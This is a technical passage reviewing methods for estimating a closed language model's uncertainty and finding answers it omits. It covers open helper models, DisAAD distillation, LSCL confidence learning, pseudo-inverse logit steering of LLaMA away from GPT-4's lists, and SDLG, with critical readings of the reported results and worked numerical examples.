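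A model judging free-text answers also tends to favour models similar to itself. In one of Goel and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71 per cent of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5 7B as correct, compared with 67 per cent of those from Llama 3.1 70B. Yet on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51. Across nine judges, more similar models got higher marks even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. An open model from a different family than the closed one is therefore a safer choice, though its judgements are still not independent of the closed model's.

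### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap in knowledge between the two models determines the number of false alarms. Llama 2 70B was 15 points less accurate than GPT-4 on average in 2023, but the gap ranged from zero on US foreign policy to 31 points on popular misconceptions.

*Deep Learning-based Method for Expressing Knowledge Boundary of Black-Box LLM* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested one small open model, Qwen2-7B, and two closed ones, Qwen-flash and Doubao-flash, on Chinese professional exams. Going by the reported counts, the open model got about 81 per cent of the medical questions right, while the closed models got 92 and 93 per cent. In finance it got 66 per cent, against 82 and 85. It therefore trailed by 11 to 12 points in medicine and 16 to 19 in finance. Qwen2-7B is far from the strongest open model, and a larger one would presumably do better, but many users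 who want to keep computing costs low will run a model of about this size.

A gap of this kind makes a larger share of flags false alarms as the closed model improves. Suppose the closed model gets 95 of 100 questions right, the open model gets 75, and the user flags every question the open model can't answer. At most five of the 25 flags can be real errors, so at least 20 are false alarms. With GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, by contrast, nearly half of such flags would have been real errors, mainly because GPT-4 made so many.

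Smaller models know some things that larger ones don't. Goel and colleagues trained models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and models with 7 to 9 billion on fifteen language tasks. Judging by their averages, the smaller model was right on about a fifth of the questions the larger one got wrong. The tasks mostly didn't test rare facts, but the result is still a reason to consider a weak helper's objections.

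### Fitting the helper to the closed model

One way to address these problems is to train the open model to resemble the closed model it will score. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for this called DisAAD, which trains a small open model, usually a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters, in four steps.

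The researchers first collect the closed model's answers to 100 prompts, half from real conversations with chatbots and half from the dataset they will use for testing. They give the model each prompt 15 times, once at a temperature close to zero and 14 times at a higher one. After removing very short or repetitive answers, they keep the low-temperature answer and the nine others most similar to it, which produces 1,000 examples.

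Next, they train the helper to predict the closed model's words. They keep the helper's original weights fixed and train a small set of additional ones, so a few consumer graphics cards are enough.

At the same time, they train a second small model, the discriminator, to tell the closed model's answers from the helper's. The helper's training then penalises answers that the discriminator recognises as the helper's:

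loss = −log p(closed model's words) + λ × [−log D(helper's own answer)]

D is the probability the discriminator assigns to an answer having come from the closed model, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Training alternates two updates of the discriminator with one update of the helper until the discriminator can barely tell the helper's answers from the closed model's.

Finally, the researchers feed a new answer from the closed model through the helper and read the helper's logits at each token. They use the logits and not the probabilities because softmax removes the overall level of the scores. If two tokens have logits of 12 and 10, the first gets a probability of 0.88. It gets exactly the same probability if the logits are 4 and 2. Cui and colleagues treat each logit as an amount of evidence, written α, so the first case has much more evidence behind it than the second. They set negative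 logits to zero and calculate two quantities from the K highest:

EU = K / Σ(α + 1)

AU = −Σ (α / α₀) × [ψ(α + 1) − ψ(α₀ + 1)]

Here α₀ is the total evidence and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. Epistemic uncertainty (EU) is high when the total evidence is low. Aleatoric uncertainty (AU) is high when several tokens have similar amounts of evidence. A token's reliability is −AU × EU, and the answer's score is the average reliability of the least reliable fifth of its tokens.

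With logits of 12 and 10, EU is 0.083 and AU is 0.67, so the reliability is −0.056. With logits of 4 and 2, EU is 0.25 and AU is 0.56, so the reliability falls to −0.14. Softmax gives the same probabilities in both cases, but this score ranks the second token as much less reliable. That lower rank may not be justified, because ordinary language model training depends only on the differences between logits, and nothing directly forces their overall level to reflect how much the model has learned.

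### What the fitting achieved

The table gives the AUROC for GPT-4's answers on three sets of questions. The sampling methods used ten answers from GPT-4 for each question.

| Questions | Best sampling method | Helper's entropy | Helper's logit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| TriviaQA | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

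The helper beat the sampling methods on all three sets while scoring only one answer per question. Cui and colleagues report an average improvement of 18.2 per cent over the strongest rival, or 11 points of AUROC. The logits helped substantially on TruthfulQA and by about a point or less elsewhere. The method also needs relatively few answers from the closed model. Collecting the examples takes about 1,500, as many as a ten-sample method uses on 150 questions.

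But the fitting contributed little. On TruthfulQA, the only dataset where Cui and colleagues compare results before and after fitting, the same Llama model had an AUROC of 0.78 for GPT-4's answers before fitting and 0.81 after. That gain of 0.03 is about the size of the margin of error they give for the fitted result. With Llama 2 70B and Qwen3 32B as targets, the gains were 0.02 and 0.03. So most of the helper's success is evidence for the plain transfer argument or the scoring method, not for imitation.

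It is also hard to reconcile with the AUROC of 0.54 that Shrivastava and colleagues got on TruthfulQA with a much larger open model. They used Llama 2's confidence in its own multiple-choice answer, whereas the unfitted helper read the words GPT-4 had written, which may explain part of the difference. The studies also marked answers differently. On TruthfulQA, Cui and colleagues counted an answer as right if a program called BLEURT scored it as similar enough to a reference text, so a helper could do well partly by detecting unusual phrasing.

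The fitting has two limitations. Half of the prompts came from the dataset used for testing, so the results apply to familiar kinds of question. More seriously, the selection of examples removes some of the closed model's uncertainty. Suppose GPT-4 names the numbat in eight of 15 answers, including the low-temperature one, and the bilby in seven. If the similarity measure groups the answers by animal, the researchers keep all eight numbat answers and only two bilby answers. The helper then learns from examples that are 80 per cent numbat, although GPT-4 gave that answer only 53 per cent of the time.

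Cui and colleagues also prove that the distribution of k sampled answers to a prompt approaches the closed model's true distribution as k grows. The proof applies to the sample before any such selection, and it doesn't show that the helper will predict GPT-4's uncertainty on new questions.

Training on 1,000 examples also can't teach a model with 3 billion parameters the facts that only GPT-4 has learned. Fitting probably helps most with the mismatch of style that spoiled the scores in Manakul and colleagues' biographies. Most false alarms about rare facts should remain, and a helper that copied GPT-4 perfectly would also copy its confident errors.

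Cui and colleagues found that a helper with 3 billion parameters did better than one with 8 billion, scoring 0.80 rather than 0.78 on Llama 2 70B's answers. They suggest that larger models are more overconfident. A two-point difference on one dataset is weak support for that, and the larger Llama 2 was generally the better helper in Shrivastava and colleagues' tests.

For list questions, the most interesting part is the separation of AU from EU. In one of the paper's examples, a model has to name a country that has held the Olympic Games. For "America", the helper has high AU because there are several right answers, and low EU because it has plenty of evidence. For "New York", which is not a country, both are high. If this worked reliably, it would distinguish a model that spreads probability over many right answers from one that doesn't know the answer. But this is a single example, and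 the final score multiplies AU by EU, so an answer still loses some reliability when many others would also be right.

### Learning from the closed model's own record

A researcher can also train a small network on the closed model's past successes and failures, rather than rely on an open model's knowledge. Sheng and colleagues propose LSCL (LLM-Supervised Confidence Learning), which gives the network three inputs: the question, the closed model's answer and the closed model's probability for that answer. Unlike the question score that Zhu and colleagues tested, LSCL takes the answer into account. It also doesn't assume that two models are uncertain about the same questions. However, it needs the answer's probability, which many providers of closed models don't disclose.

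The training target combines the probability, p, with whether the answer was right:

target = p if the answer is right, and 1 − p if it is wrong

The network's predictions of this target fall into three states. High values mean "Know", low values mean "Unknow" and those in between mean "Sciolism", an old word for superficial knowledge. The program picks the two cut-offs that best reproduce the states of the training answers. For Qwen-flash on medical questions they were 0.70 and 0.28, which gives the following results for some invented probabilities:

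| Closed model's probability | Target if right | Target if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95, Know | 0.05, Unknow |
| 0.60 | 0.60, Sciolism | 0.40, Sciolism |
| 0.30 | 0.30, Sciolism | 0.70, Know |

"Unknow" is therefore a misleading name. It covers confident wrong answers, while unsure answers usually fall under "Sciolism". The last row shows a flaw in the formula, which gives a wrong answer with a probability of 0.30 a higher target than a right one, and here even counts it as knowledge. This has a limited effect in practice because most of the closed models' answers had probabilities close to 1.

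When the closed model answers a new question, nobody yet knows whether the answer is right, so the network has to estimate the target. It uses BERT, a small open language model, to turn the question and the answer into vectors and compares them. It then combines the comparison with p and produces a weight, w, between 0 and 1. Training pulls the prediction towards

w × p + (1 − w) × (1 − p)

If p is 0.95, this comes to 0.86 when w is 0.9 and 0.14 when w is 0.1. In effect, w is the network's estimate of whether to trust the closed model's confidence.

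Sheng and colleagues tested LSCL on the medical and financial exams, with more than 25,000 training questions for each. They measured F1, averaged over the three states. A state's F1 is high only when the method finds most of the answers in that state and wrongly assigns few others to it.

| Closed model and exam | Best simpler method | LSCL | LSCL with stated confidence instead of probability |
|---|---|---|---|
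| Qwen-flash, medicine | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Qwen-flash, finance | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Doubao-flash, medicine | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Doubao-flash, finance | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.59 |

The simpler methods were token probability with trained cut-offs and three ways of asking the model about its own knowledge. LSCL had the best F1 in every case, partly because it learned from tens of thousands of marked answers. The last column shows the results that apply to models that return no probabilities. In that column, the network did worse than the best simpler method on medicine and better on finance, but for Doubao-flash, and for Qwen-flash on medicine, that simpler method used token probabilities.

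LSCL's weak point is its "Unknow" label, the one a user would most want to act on. In finance, about 64 per cent of Qwen-flash's answers with this label were right, as were 63 per cent of Doubao-flash's, so someone who discarded them would lose more right answers than wrong ones. For medicine, the paper gives 41 per cent for both models. Their figures for "Sciolism" are also identical, which suggests a copying error. The "Know" label was more dependable, with between 84 and 98 per cent of those answers from the closed models being right.

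Both exams limit the answers to fixed options, which makes a single probability easy to interpret. To use LSCL on a list of animals, someone would have to turn the entries into yes-or-no questions and mark thousands of similar ones for training. The network might then learn that the closed model is unreliable about lizards, for example. It would be less likely to recognise the one invented lizard in a list, because its training teaches it how the closed model tends to behave and very little about zoology.

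### An open model that reads the answer against a document

Singh and colleagues used 72,135 samples from five datasets to train classifiers that judge an answer by an open model's internal activity as it reads the answer alongside a source document. The classifiers don't need the closed model's probabilities or a record of its past answers.

The seven open models ranged from half a billion to nine billion parameters, but their best AUROCs on the main test were within 2.3 points of each other. At first sight, this undermines the worry about weak helpers, because it suggests that it doesn't matter how much less an open model has learned than a closed one.

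The result doesn't reach that far, because the facts are in the document and the open model only has to compare two texts. Measures of the open model's attention, including how much goes to the document, made up over 88 per cent of the importance in one of the classifiers. Other inputs, such as the share of words in common, also compare the answer with the document. A few reflect what the model may have stored, including the strength of the layers that researchers associate with memorised facts. But when Singh and colleagues tested longer documents, that signal had the opposite meaning.

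Stored knowledge may have helped a little on medical texts, where the AUROC rose from 0.95 for a model with 1.4 billion parameters to 0.99 for one with 7 billion. Singh and colleagues attribute the rise to the larger models' knowledge of biomedicine, but the smallest model scored 0.97, higher than two larger ones.

On a collection of documents not used in training, the classifiers' AUROC fell to between 0.73 and 0.77. These documents averaged about 3,000 characters, while the training documents had at most 1,200, and Singh and colleagues attribute most of the drop to this difference in length.

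The AUROC of 0.85 that Singh and colleagues report for GPT-4's answers is not evidence about GPT-4, because their processed data did not record which model wrote each answer. They instead divided the answers into artificial groups of 377. Their overall result across all the generating models does not depend on those groups.

A document-based check can approve a false answer if the document contains the same error, and it can reject a true answer that the document leaves out. To check the short-beaked echidna this way, a user would first have to find a reliable page about where it lives. Such a page would mention New Guinea, so the user could cross the echidna off the list without running a model.

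## Finding and suppressing answers close in meaning to those already given

The methods described so far assess answers that the closed model has already written, so they cannot find an animal that GPT-4 left off its list. To look for missing answers, Wen and colleagues asked LLaMA-2-13B the same question and steered it away from GPT-4's answers. Their program lowers the scores of the tokens that begin those answers. It also lowers the scores of tokens with similar meanings, because blocking only "pea" would still let LLaMA write "peas".

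Raising the temperature, which made GPT-4 produce scrambled text, can't target particular answers in this way. It brings the numbat's probability closer to the koala's but never above it, and it also brings the probability of every nonsensical token closer to the koala's.

### From GPT-4's list to LLaMA's next word

The penalty works through LLaMA's output matrix, E. This has one row for each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary, and each row is a list of 5,120 numbers called the token's output vector. At every step LLaMA condenses the text so far into an internal vector, x, which also has 5,120 numbers. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies its output vector by x, number by number, and adds up the products. For the whole vocabulary at once, this is

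y₁ = Ex

The program then does the following:

1. It takes the first token of each of GPT-4's answers, the anchor token, and removes repeats. If n different anchors remain, it makes a list of 32,000 numbers, Δy, with 1/n at each anchor and 0 everywhere else.
2. It looks for an internal vector, δx, that would give the vocabulary these scores. There is usually no exact solution, because δx has 5,120 numbers to choose and 32,000 scores to match. The program takes the closest fit, meaning the one with the smallest sum of squared errors. The formula is δx = E⁺Δy, where E⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of E, equal to (EᵀE)⁻¹Eᵀ.
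3. It turns δx back into scores and subtracts a multiple of them from LLaMA's logits: y₂ = y₁ − λEδx. Wen and colleagues set the strength, λ, to 80.
4. It applies softmax to y₂ and samples the next token.

Wen and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 from the most probable tokens that together made up 90 per cent of the probability, with a mild penalty for repetition. The program uses the adjusted logits for every token LLaMA writes, but it calculates the adjustment only once per question because Δy stays the same.

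y₁ is a logit, since softmax comes later, though Wen and colleagues call it a probability. They also describe Δy as the probability distribution of the existing answers, because its entries add up to 1, and δx as the nearest "semantic representation" of those answers. But E⁺ treats the entries of Δy as logits. With 40 anchors, each anchor has a logit of 0.025 and every other token has 0, which would make an anchor only 2.5 per cent more probable than any non-anchor token. δx is therefore better understood as a direction in which the anchors' logits rise than as an estimate of either model's internal state when it produced the answer "carrots". λ determines how far the program moves in the opposite direction.

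The formula can be rearranged to show this movement:

y₂ = E(x − λδx)

Subtracting the penalty from the logits is therefore the same as shifting LLaMA's internal vector by a fixed amount before the model calculates any logits.

### Why similar tokens share the penalty

Combining the steps gives a penalty of λEE⁺Δy. The matrix P = EE⁺ spreads the penalty from the anchors to other tokens. Without it, the program would subtract λ/n from each anchor and leave every other token unchanged.

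The pseudo-inverse satisfies E⁺E = I, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged. It follows that

P² = E(E⁺E)E⁺ = EE⁺ = P

so applying P twice has the same effect as applying it once. P is also symmetric, which makes it an orthogonal projection. It takes any list of 32,000 scores and returns the nearest list that the output matrix could produce from some internal vector.

If "pea" and "peas" had the same output vector, they would have the same logit for any internal vector. No internal vector could then produce a list that marks "pea" with 1 and "peas" with 0, and the nearest possible list would give them equal scores. For the same reason, tokens with similar output vectors get similar penalties.

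### A worked example

Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, each output vector has two numbers, and λ is 2. GPT-4 has listed only "pea" so far, so "pea" is the only anchor.

| Token | Output vector | Logit | Probability at first | After penalising "pea" alone | After the projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pea | (1, 0) | 2 | 41% | 9% | 29% |
| peas | (1, 0) | 1.8 | 34% | 53% | 24% |
| okra | (0, 1) | 1 | 15% | 24% | 29% |
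| kale | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 9% | 14% | 18% |

The logits in this example are invented. Real tokens with identical vectors would have identical logits, so the identical vectors here represent tokens that are nearly alike.

Penalising "pea" alone lowers its logit from 2 to 0, and most of the probability it loses goes to "peas", which becomes the most likely answer at 53 per cent. With the projection, Δy is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the closest fit is δx = (0.5, 0). Multiplying by E gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), so the logits of "pea" and "peas" each fall by 2 × 0.5 = 1. The probability of "peas" falls from 34 to 24 per cent, and that of "okra" rises from 15 to 29 per cent.

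"Pea" keeps much more probability under the projection than under the direct penalty, 29 per cent against 9, because it now shares the penalty with "peas". Their combined probability still falls further under the projection, from 75 per cent to 53 rather than 62. But when a word has many variants, sharing weakens the penalty on each one. If ten tokens had the same vector as "pea", each would lose only 0.2.

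### Similar in meaning, or just the same kind of thing

In the example, okra's vector has nothing in common with pea's. In a real model the two would probably be somewhat similar, because a token's output vector reflects the contexts it follows, and the names of different vegetables follow many of the same contexts.

Suppose okra's vector is (0.6, 0.8) instead and everything else stays the same. The projection takes 0.90 from "pea" and "peas", and 0.33 from okra, which GPT-4 never mentioned. Kale gains 0.26 because the entries of P can be negative. Okra's probability rises to only 20 per cent instead of 29. The method doesn't distinguish a second spelling of an old answer from a new answer of the same kind, and it penalises both.

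A penalty that spread from carrots and spinach to vegetables in general would make LLaMA more likely to name other kinds of food, and this may have shaped its answers. GPT-4's 78 foods rich in vitamin A but low in fat were nearly all fruits and vegetables, while 12 of LLaMA's 18 were something else, including liver, yogurt, clams, shrimp and vegetable oils. LLaMA might have written a similar list without the penalty, though.

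It is also unclear how alike two spellings of a word are inside a model. In *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling*, Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that 35 per cent of Llama 2's vocabulary consists of tokens that differ from another only in capitals, spacing or a plural ending. To study perfect duplicates, they gave every token in a small model's vocabulary a twin and picked one of the two at random each time the token appeared. After training, the twins' input vectors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The similarity was higher for common tokens than for rare ones.

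When Schäfer and colleagues merged natural near-duplicates such as "now" and "Now" into one token, the model got worse at predicting text. The two forms evidently carry different information, so they are less alike than the artificial twins. This is only indirect evidence about Wen and colleagues' method, because that method uses output vectors and a model about a hundred times larger. Still, it suggests that the penalty will spread less reliably between rare words. Many answers near the end of a long list begin with rare words or fragments of them.

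### How strong the penalty is

The penalty on each anchor is much smaller than the λ of 80, because the program divides λ by the number of anchors and the projection then shrinks the result further. An average list has 52 answers, but some share a first token, so suppose there are 40 anchors. Each then has a penalty of 80/40 = 2 before the projection.

The projection reduces the penalty further. Each anchor keeps a fraction of its own penalty equal to its diagonal entry in P, which was 0.5 for "pea" in the example. The diagonal entries of a projection add up to the number of dimensions it projects onto, here 5,120, so their average over 32,000 tokens is 0.16. With a penalty of 2 logits, an average anchor therefore loses about 0.3, whereas subtracting λΔy directly would take the full 2. At a temperature of 0.7, a loss of 0.3 cuts the anchor's odds against an unaffected token by a little over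 a third, while a loss of 2 would cut them by 94 per cent.

The average of 0.16 is over the whole vocabulary, and the values for a particular question's anchors may be far from it. Tokens with unusual vectors have larger diagonal entries. Penalizing one anchor also penalizes others, so the first tokens of forty fruits and vegetables could each lose much more than 0.3. If ten other anchors each added 0.05 of their penalty to an anchor's own, that anchor would lose another full logit. Anyone reusing the method should calculate P for the actual anchors before choosing λ.

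Wen and colleagues claim without proof that the method leaves the rest of the distribution almost intact, and the same algebra supports this. Because P² = P, the squares of the entries in any row add up to that row's diagonal entry. For an average token, the squares of the other 31,999 entries add up to about 0.13, so a typical entry is around 0.002. With 40 anchors and a mix of positive and negative entries, an unrelated token's logit would change by a few hundredths.

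Dividing by the number of anchors makes the penalty on each answer weakest for the longest lists, where LLaMA has the most old answers to avoid. Each anchor starts with a penalty of 4 when there are 20 anchors, but only 1 when there are 80.

### Tests on 200 questions

Wen and colleagues compared the full method with two simpler ones on 200 questions picked at random from their 953. The first, "Prompt", only asks LLaMA for more answers. The second, "MASK", lowers the scores of the anchor tokens directly, without the pseudo-inverse.

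The reported "exact match" is the share of low-confidence answers in LLaMA's response, as judged by a web check that human annotators confirmed. The term usually means the share of answers identical to a reference answer. Here, an answer counts as low-confidence if it is correct and GPT-4 had left it out, or if GPT-4 misjudges it when asked. If LLaMA gives 20 answers, of which six are correct and missing from GPT-4's list and three are false ones that GPT-4 accepts, the exact match is 9/20, or 0.45. A higher score can therefore come from more false answers as well as from more correct ones.

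The overlap rate measures how much of the response repeats GPT-4's list, so lower is better. F1 measures how many words the response shares with the low-confidence answers in that list.

| Method | Exact match | F1 | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking GPT-4 itself for more | | | 0.535 |
| Asking LLaMA-2-13B for more | 0.300 | 0.461 | 0.490 |
| Masking anchors, LLaMA-2-7B | 0.458 | 0.570 | 0.342 |
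| Masking anchors, LLaMA-2-13B | 0.470 | 0.587 | 0.344 |
| Full method, λ = 60 | | | 0.419 |
| Full method, λ = 70 | | | 0.352 |
| Full method, λ = 80 | 0.481 | 0.587 | 0.326 |

Steering clearly helps. When asked for more answers, GPT-4 gave repeats more than half the time, compared with about a third for the steered LLaMA. But masking alone accounts for 0.170 of the 0.181 gain in exact match over simple prompting, and for 0.146 of the 0.164 fall in overlap. The pseudo-inverse, the most elaborate part of the method, adds 0.011 to exact match and nothing to F1. That gain is about the same as from moving from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to the 13-billion one.

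Wen and colleagues give no error bars and did no significance analysis because, according to their paper's checklist, repeating the manual checks would have cost too much. The standard error can be roughly estimated from the three LLaMA responses they print in full, which have 18, 20 and 18 answers. At that rate, 200 questions would produce about 3,700 answers. If the answers were independent, the standard error of the difference between two methods would be about 0.012, slightly more than the whole gain from the pseudo-inverse, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

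The result also depends on λ. The full method repeated GPT-4's answers more than masking did at 60 and 70, and less only at 80. Overlap was still falling at 80, so a stronger penalty might reduce it further, but it might also start to damage the text.

The masking result is also odd. If masking lowered each anchor's logit by the full 2, it should have removed nearly all the repeats that begin with an anchor token, yet the overlap stayed at 0.344. The mask may have been weaker, as the paper doesn't give a separate strength for it, or most of the remaining repeats may begin with some other token. The measure could also be part of the explanation, because Wen and colleagues define overlap as a proportion of words. All 18 of LLaMA's lighthouses and most of GPT-4's have "Light" or "Lighthouse" in their names, so a count of shared words would find overlap even between different lighthouses.

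### Repeats that get through and new answers that don't

In the responses that Wen and colleagues print, the penalty was evidently too weak to stop some of the most obvious answers. LLaMA listed carrots and spinach even though they are the first two foods on GPT-4's list and their first tokens were therefore anchors. It also began its list of capitals with Brussels and Ottawa, which are third and fourth on GPT-4's list.

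Other repeats got through because they began with a different word from the original answer. LLaMA's first food was "Bell peppers". GPT-4 had listed them as "Red Bell Peppers", so the anchor was "Red", and "Bell" had no penalty of its own. Parsley reappeared in "Fresh herbs like basil, parsley and dill", and GPT-4's "Moscow" reappeared as "Moskva". Wen and colleagues convert answers to lower case and the singular before comparing them. This would match "Peas" with "pea" but not "Moskva" with "Moscow", so their program may well have counted "Moskva" as new.

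A shared first token can also block new answers. GPT-4 listed Port Vila, so the penalty falls on "Port" and makes LLaMA less likely to suggest Port Moresby. That city is missing from both models' lists, although it is the capital of Papua New Guinea, which has more than two official languages. Twelve of GPT-4's 97 lighthouses have names beginning with "Cape", and none of LLaMA's 18 do. The problem is worse when the first token is only a fragment of a word. If "quokka" is on the list and begins with the token "qu", as in the earlier example, the penalty also falls on "quoll".

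Since the program applies the penalty at every step, the penalty can also interfere in the middle of a name. GPT-4's list includes the "Lighthouse of Genoa", so the first token of "Lighthouse" is an anchor and is penalized even when LLaMA needs it to finish a name, as it does for almost every lighthouse it writes.

Some of these problems have a fairly simple remedy. A program could leave "Port" alone and penalise "Vila" only when it follows "Port", which would block Port Vila but not the other capital that starts with "Port". It would need to compare the partly written answer with the whole list at each step, but that takes very little computing. The program still wouldn't recognise an answer that repeats an earlier one in different words, as with bell peppers.

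Steering LLaMA away from GPT-4's list may not lead to rare answers. Wen and colleagues argue that GPT-4 has used up almost all the common answers, so whatever LLaMA adds must be improbable. But GPT-4's list leaves out common wrong answers as well as rare right ones. For capitals with more than two official languages, LLaMA's answers after Brussels and Ottawa include Paris, Rome and Tokyo. These are very well-known capitals, and GPT-4 may have left them out because they don't fit. The method doesn't estimate how probable they were as answers from GPT-4.

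### Comparing whole answers by their meaning

Anchor tokens cause trouble because they represent an answer only by its first token. LLaMA could instead write freely, with complete answers compared afterwards. Sentence-embedding models turn a whole phrase into one vector, and phrases with similar meanings get similar vectors. A program can discard any new answer whose vector is too close to one already on the list. This would probably catch "Bell peppers", and it would not confuse Port Moresby with Port Vila just because they share a word. The cutoff for similarity is hard to choose, because the eastern quoll and the western quoll are different animals with very similar descriptions.

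A stricter test checks whether each of two answers implies the other. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) uses this test to group samples for semantic entropy. The test would count the two quolls as different answers, provided the model making the comparison can distinguish the two species.

Filtering wastes a modest number of answers. If the overlap rates are read as shares of answers, LLaMA would have to write about 39 answers to produce 20 new ones under simple prompting, and about 30 under the full method. Generating nine extra names takes very little computation on a model that the user runs at home. Steering would save more over repeated rounds, as LLaMA ran out of easy answers and repeated itself more.

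*Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2024) combines the two ideas by using meaning to decide which token to change. Its method, SDLG, starts from one complete answer, such as "Albert Einstein proposed the theory of relativity". It then searches for replacements that would change the meaning, such as "Schweitzer" for "Einstein", rather than ones that would preserve it, such as "introduced" for "proposed".

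It relies on a small second model that judges whether one text implies or contradicts another. The program gives this model the answer twice. It then calculates how each token's vector would have to change for the model to call the two copies contradictory, and scores every possible replacement in three ways:

- The attribution score measures how much the original token contributes to the meaning.
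- The substitution score measures how closely a swap to the new token matches the change that would produce a contradiction.
- The importance score is the probability that the language model gives to the new token at that point.

SDLG averages the three scores and makes the highest-ranked swap. It keeps the text before the new token, and the language model writes the rest. It swaps only tokens that begin a word, because changing a fragment in the middle of a word is often impractical.

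Aichberger and colleagues measured uncertainty about a single answer by calculating semantic entropy from the alternatives, then tested whether it separated right answers from wrong ones. Each method produced ten answers per question. The table shows the AUROC, averaged over four sizes of OPT, a family of open models from 2022. Diverse beam search is an older technique that generates several answers in parallel and penalises those that use the same tokens.

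| Questions | Ordinary sampling | Diverse beam search | SDLG |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| TriviaQA | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

SDLG greatly improved the measure of uncertainty only on TruthfulQA, where the answers are whole sentences. On CoQA, ten SDLG answers fell into 74 per cent more groups of different meaning than ten ordinary samples did, but the AUROC was the same. More variety evidently doesn't always make a better measure of uncertainty, but for someone looking for missing answers, variety matters more than AUROC. SDLG also needed at least 15 to 33 per cent less computing than ordinary sampling, depending on the dataset, because it reuses the beginning of the first answer.

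Diverse beam search is the most similar of these to masking, because both work on tokens and ignore their meaning. It did poorly on two of the three datasets, which suggests that varying the wording of answers is a weak substitute for varying their meaning, at least when the aim is to measure uncertainty.

SDLG would need changes before it could extend a list. It steers away from only the first answer, and Aichberger and colleagues leave accounting for all earlier answers to future work. Its search for contradictions also suits questions with one right answer better than list questions. "The koala is unique to Australia" and "the numbat is unique to Australia" are both true, so a search for contradictions gives no reason to replace "koala" with "numbat". Like Wen and colleagues' method, SDLG can run only on an open model.

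### Getting rarer answers from the models of 2026

Current models still give the same few answers. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked frontier models 100 times to write about a famous physicist. The models named only about 6 per cent of the people on Wikipedia's list of physicists, and most often chose Einstein. When the researchers asked ten times for a proof that there are infinitely many primes, they got Euclid's every time, although at least 200 proofs are known.

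The physicist result is partly due to the question, because the word "famous" makes Einstein a reasonable choice. The proof result is harder to explain this way, though a request for one proof does invite the best-known one. Kirsten and colleagues therefore also tested asking for several answers at once and asking for alternatives afterwards. Both increased variety but left a substantial gap. So better models still have the problem that Wen and colleagues found with GPT-4, which mostly repeated its answers when asked again.

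*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, to teach models to write a set of plausible answers instead of the single most probable one. On medical and general question-answering tests, the trained models found correct alternatives that models with standard training missed, and they used fewer tokens in total. Models trained to give one answer were still more accurate on their first choice.

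The model writes the set in sequence, so it generates each answer with the full text of the earlier ones in its context. It could learn to avoid "bell peppers" after "red bell peppers" without any anchor tokens. This training requires the model's weights, so a user can't apply it to GPT-4. They could apply it to the open model that searches for what GPT-4 missed, although the tests covered sets of candidate answers, not lists of fifty animals.

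Another option is to ask more models without steering them. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested 32 model configurations on questions about little-known facts with more than one verified answer. Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, gave every verified answer on 52.4 per cent of the questions. Choosing the best response from all 32 configurations for each question raised this to 81.2 per cent, and the gains stopped after 23 configurations. Changing how a question identified its subject made no significant difference to the average result.

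This is good evidence for the premise behind Wen and colleagues' search, that one model can supply answers another has missed. It may understate the benefit, because the 81.2 per cent figure counts only the best single response to each question. Merging the responses could complete some of the 206 questions on which no configuration gave every verified answer. But the experiment chose the best response by comparing each one with answers already known to be correct. A user who merges lists from several models has no verified answers to check them against, and gets the models' mistakes along with the missing answers.

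## Testing which answers the closed model does not know

Wen and colleagues had GPT-4 and a model that could search the web each judge the answers from GPT-4 and LLaMA, to find which ones lay beyond GPT-4's knowledge. They treated the second model's verdict as correct and counted any disagreement between the two as a gap in GPT-4's knowledge.

### Two verdicts and four categories

Wen and colleagues asked GPT-4 about each answer separately, with questions such as "Does kale belong to vegetables that are high in proteins?" The prompt promised a $100 tip for a correct reply and asked GPT-4 to think step by step. They then asked Microsoft Copilot the same questions, adding an instruction to search for credible information online and rely on what it found. Each model had to call the answer correct, incorrect or unverifiable.

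The two verdicts, together with the source of the answer, define four categories:

- An unqualified answer is on GPT-4's list, and the web check marks it incorrect or unverifiable.
- An inaccurate evaluation is on GPT-4's list, and GPT-4's verdict on it differs from the web check.
- A hidden correct answer comes from LLaMA, is missing from GPT-4's list, and passes the web check.
- An unexpected wrong evaluation also comes from LLaMA and is missing from GPT-4's list, and GPT-4's verdict on it differs from the web check.

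The table applies these definitions to the question about animals unique to Australia. The verdicts are invented.

| Animal | Source | Web check | GPT-4's verdict | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbat | GPT-4 | Correct | Correct | None |
| Short-beaked echidna | GPT-4 | Incorrect | Incorrect | Unqualified |
| Bilby | GPT-4 | Correct | Incorrect | Inaccurate evaluation |
| An invented lizard | GPT-4 | Unverifiable | Correct | Unqualified and inaccurate evaluation |
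| Eastern quoll | LLaMA | Correct | Correct | Hidden correct |
| Honey possum | LLaMA | Correct | Incorrect | Hidden correct and unexpected wrong evaluation |
| Southern cassowary | LLaMA | Incorrect | Correct | Unexpected wrong evaluation |
| Kiwi | LLaMA | Incorrect | Incorrect | None |

An answer can be in two categories, so the category percentages don't add up to 100. The kiwi is in none of the categories, because LLaMA's suggestion was incorrect and GPT-4 correctly rejected it.

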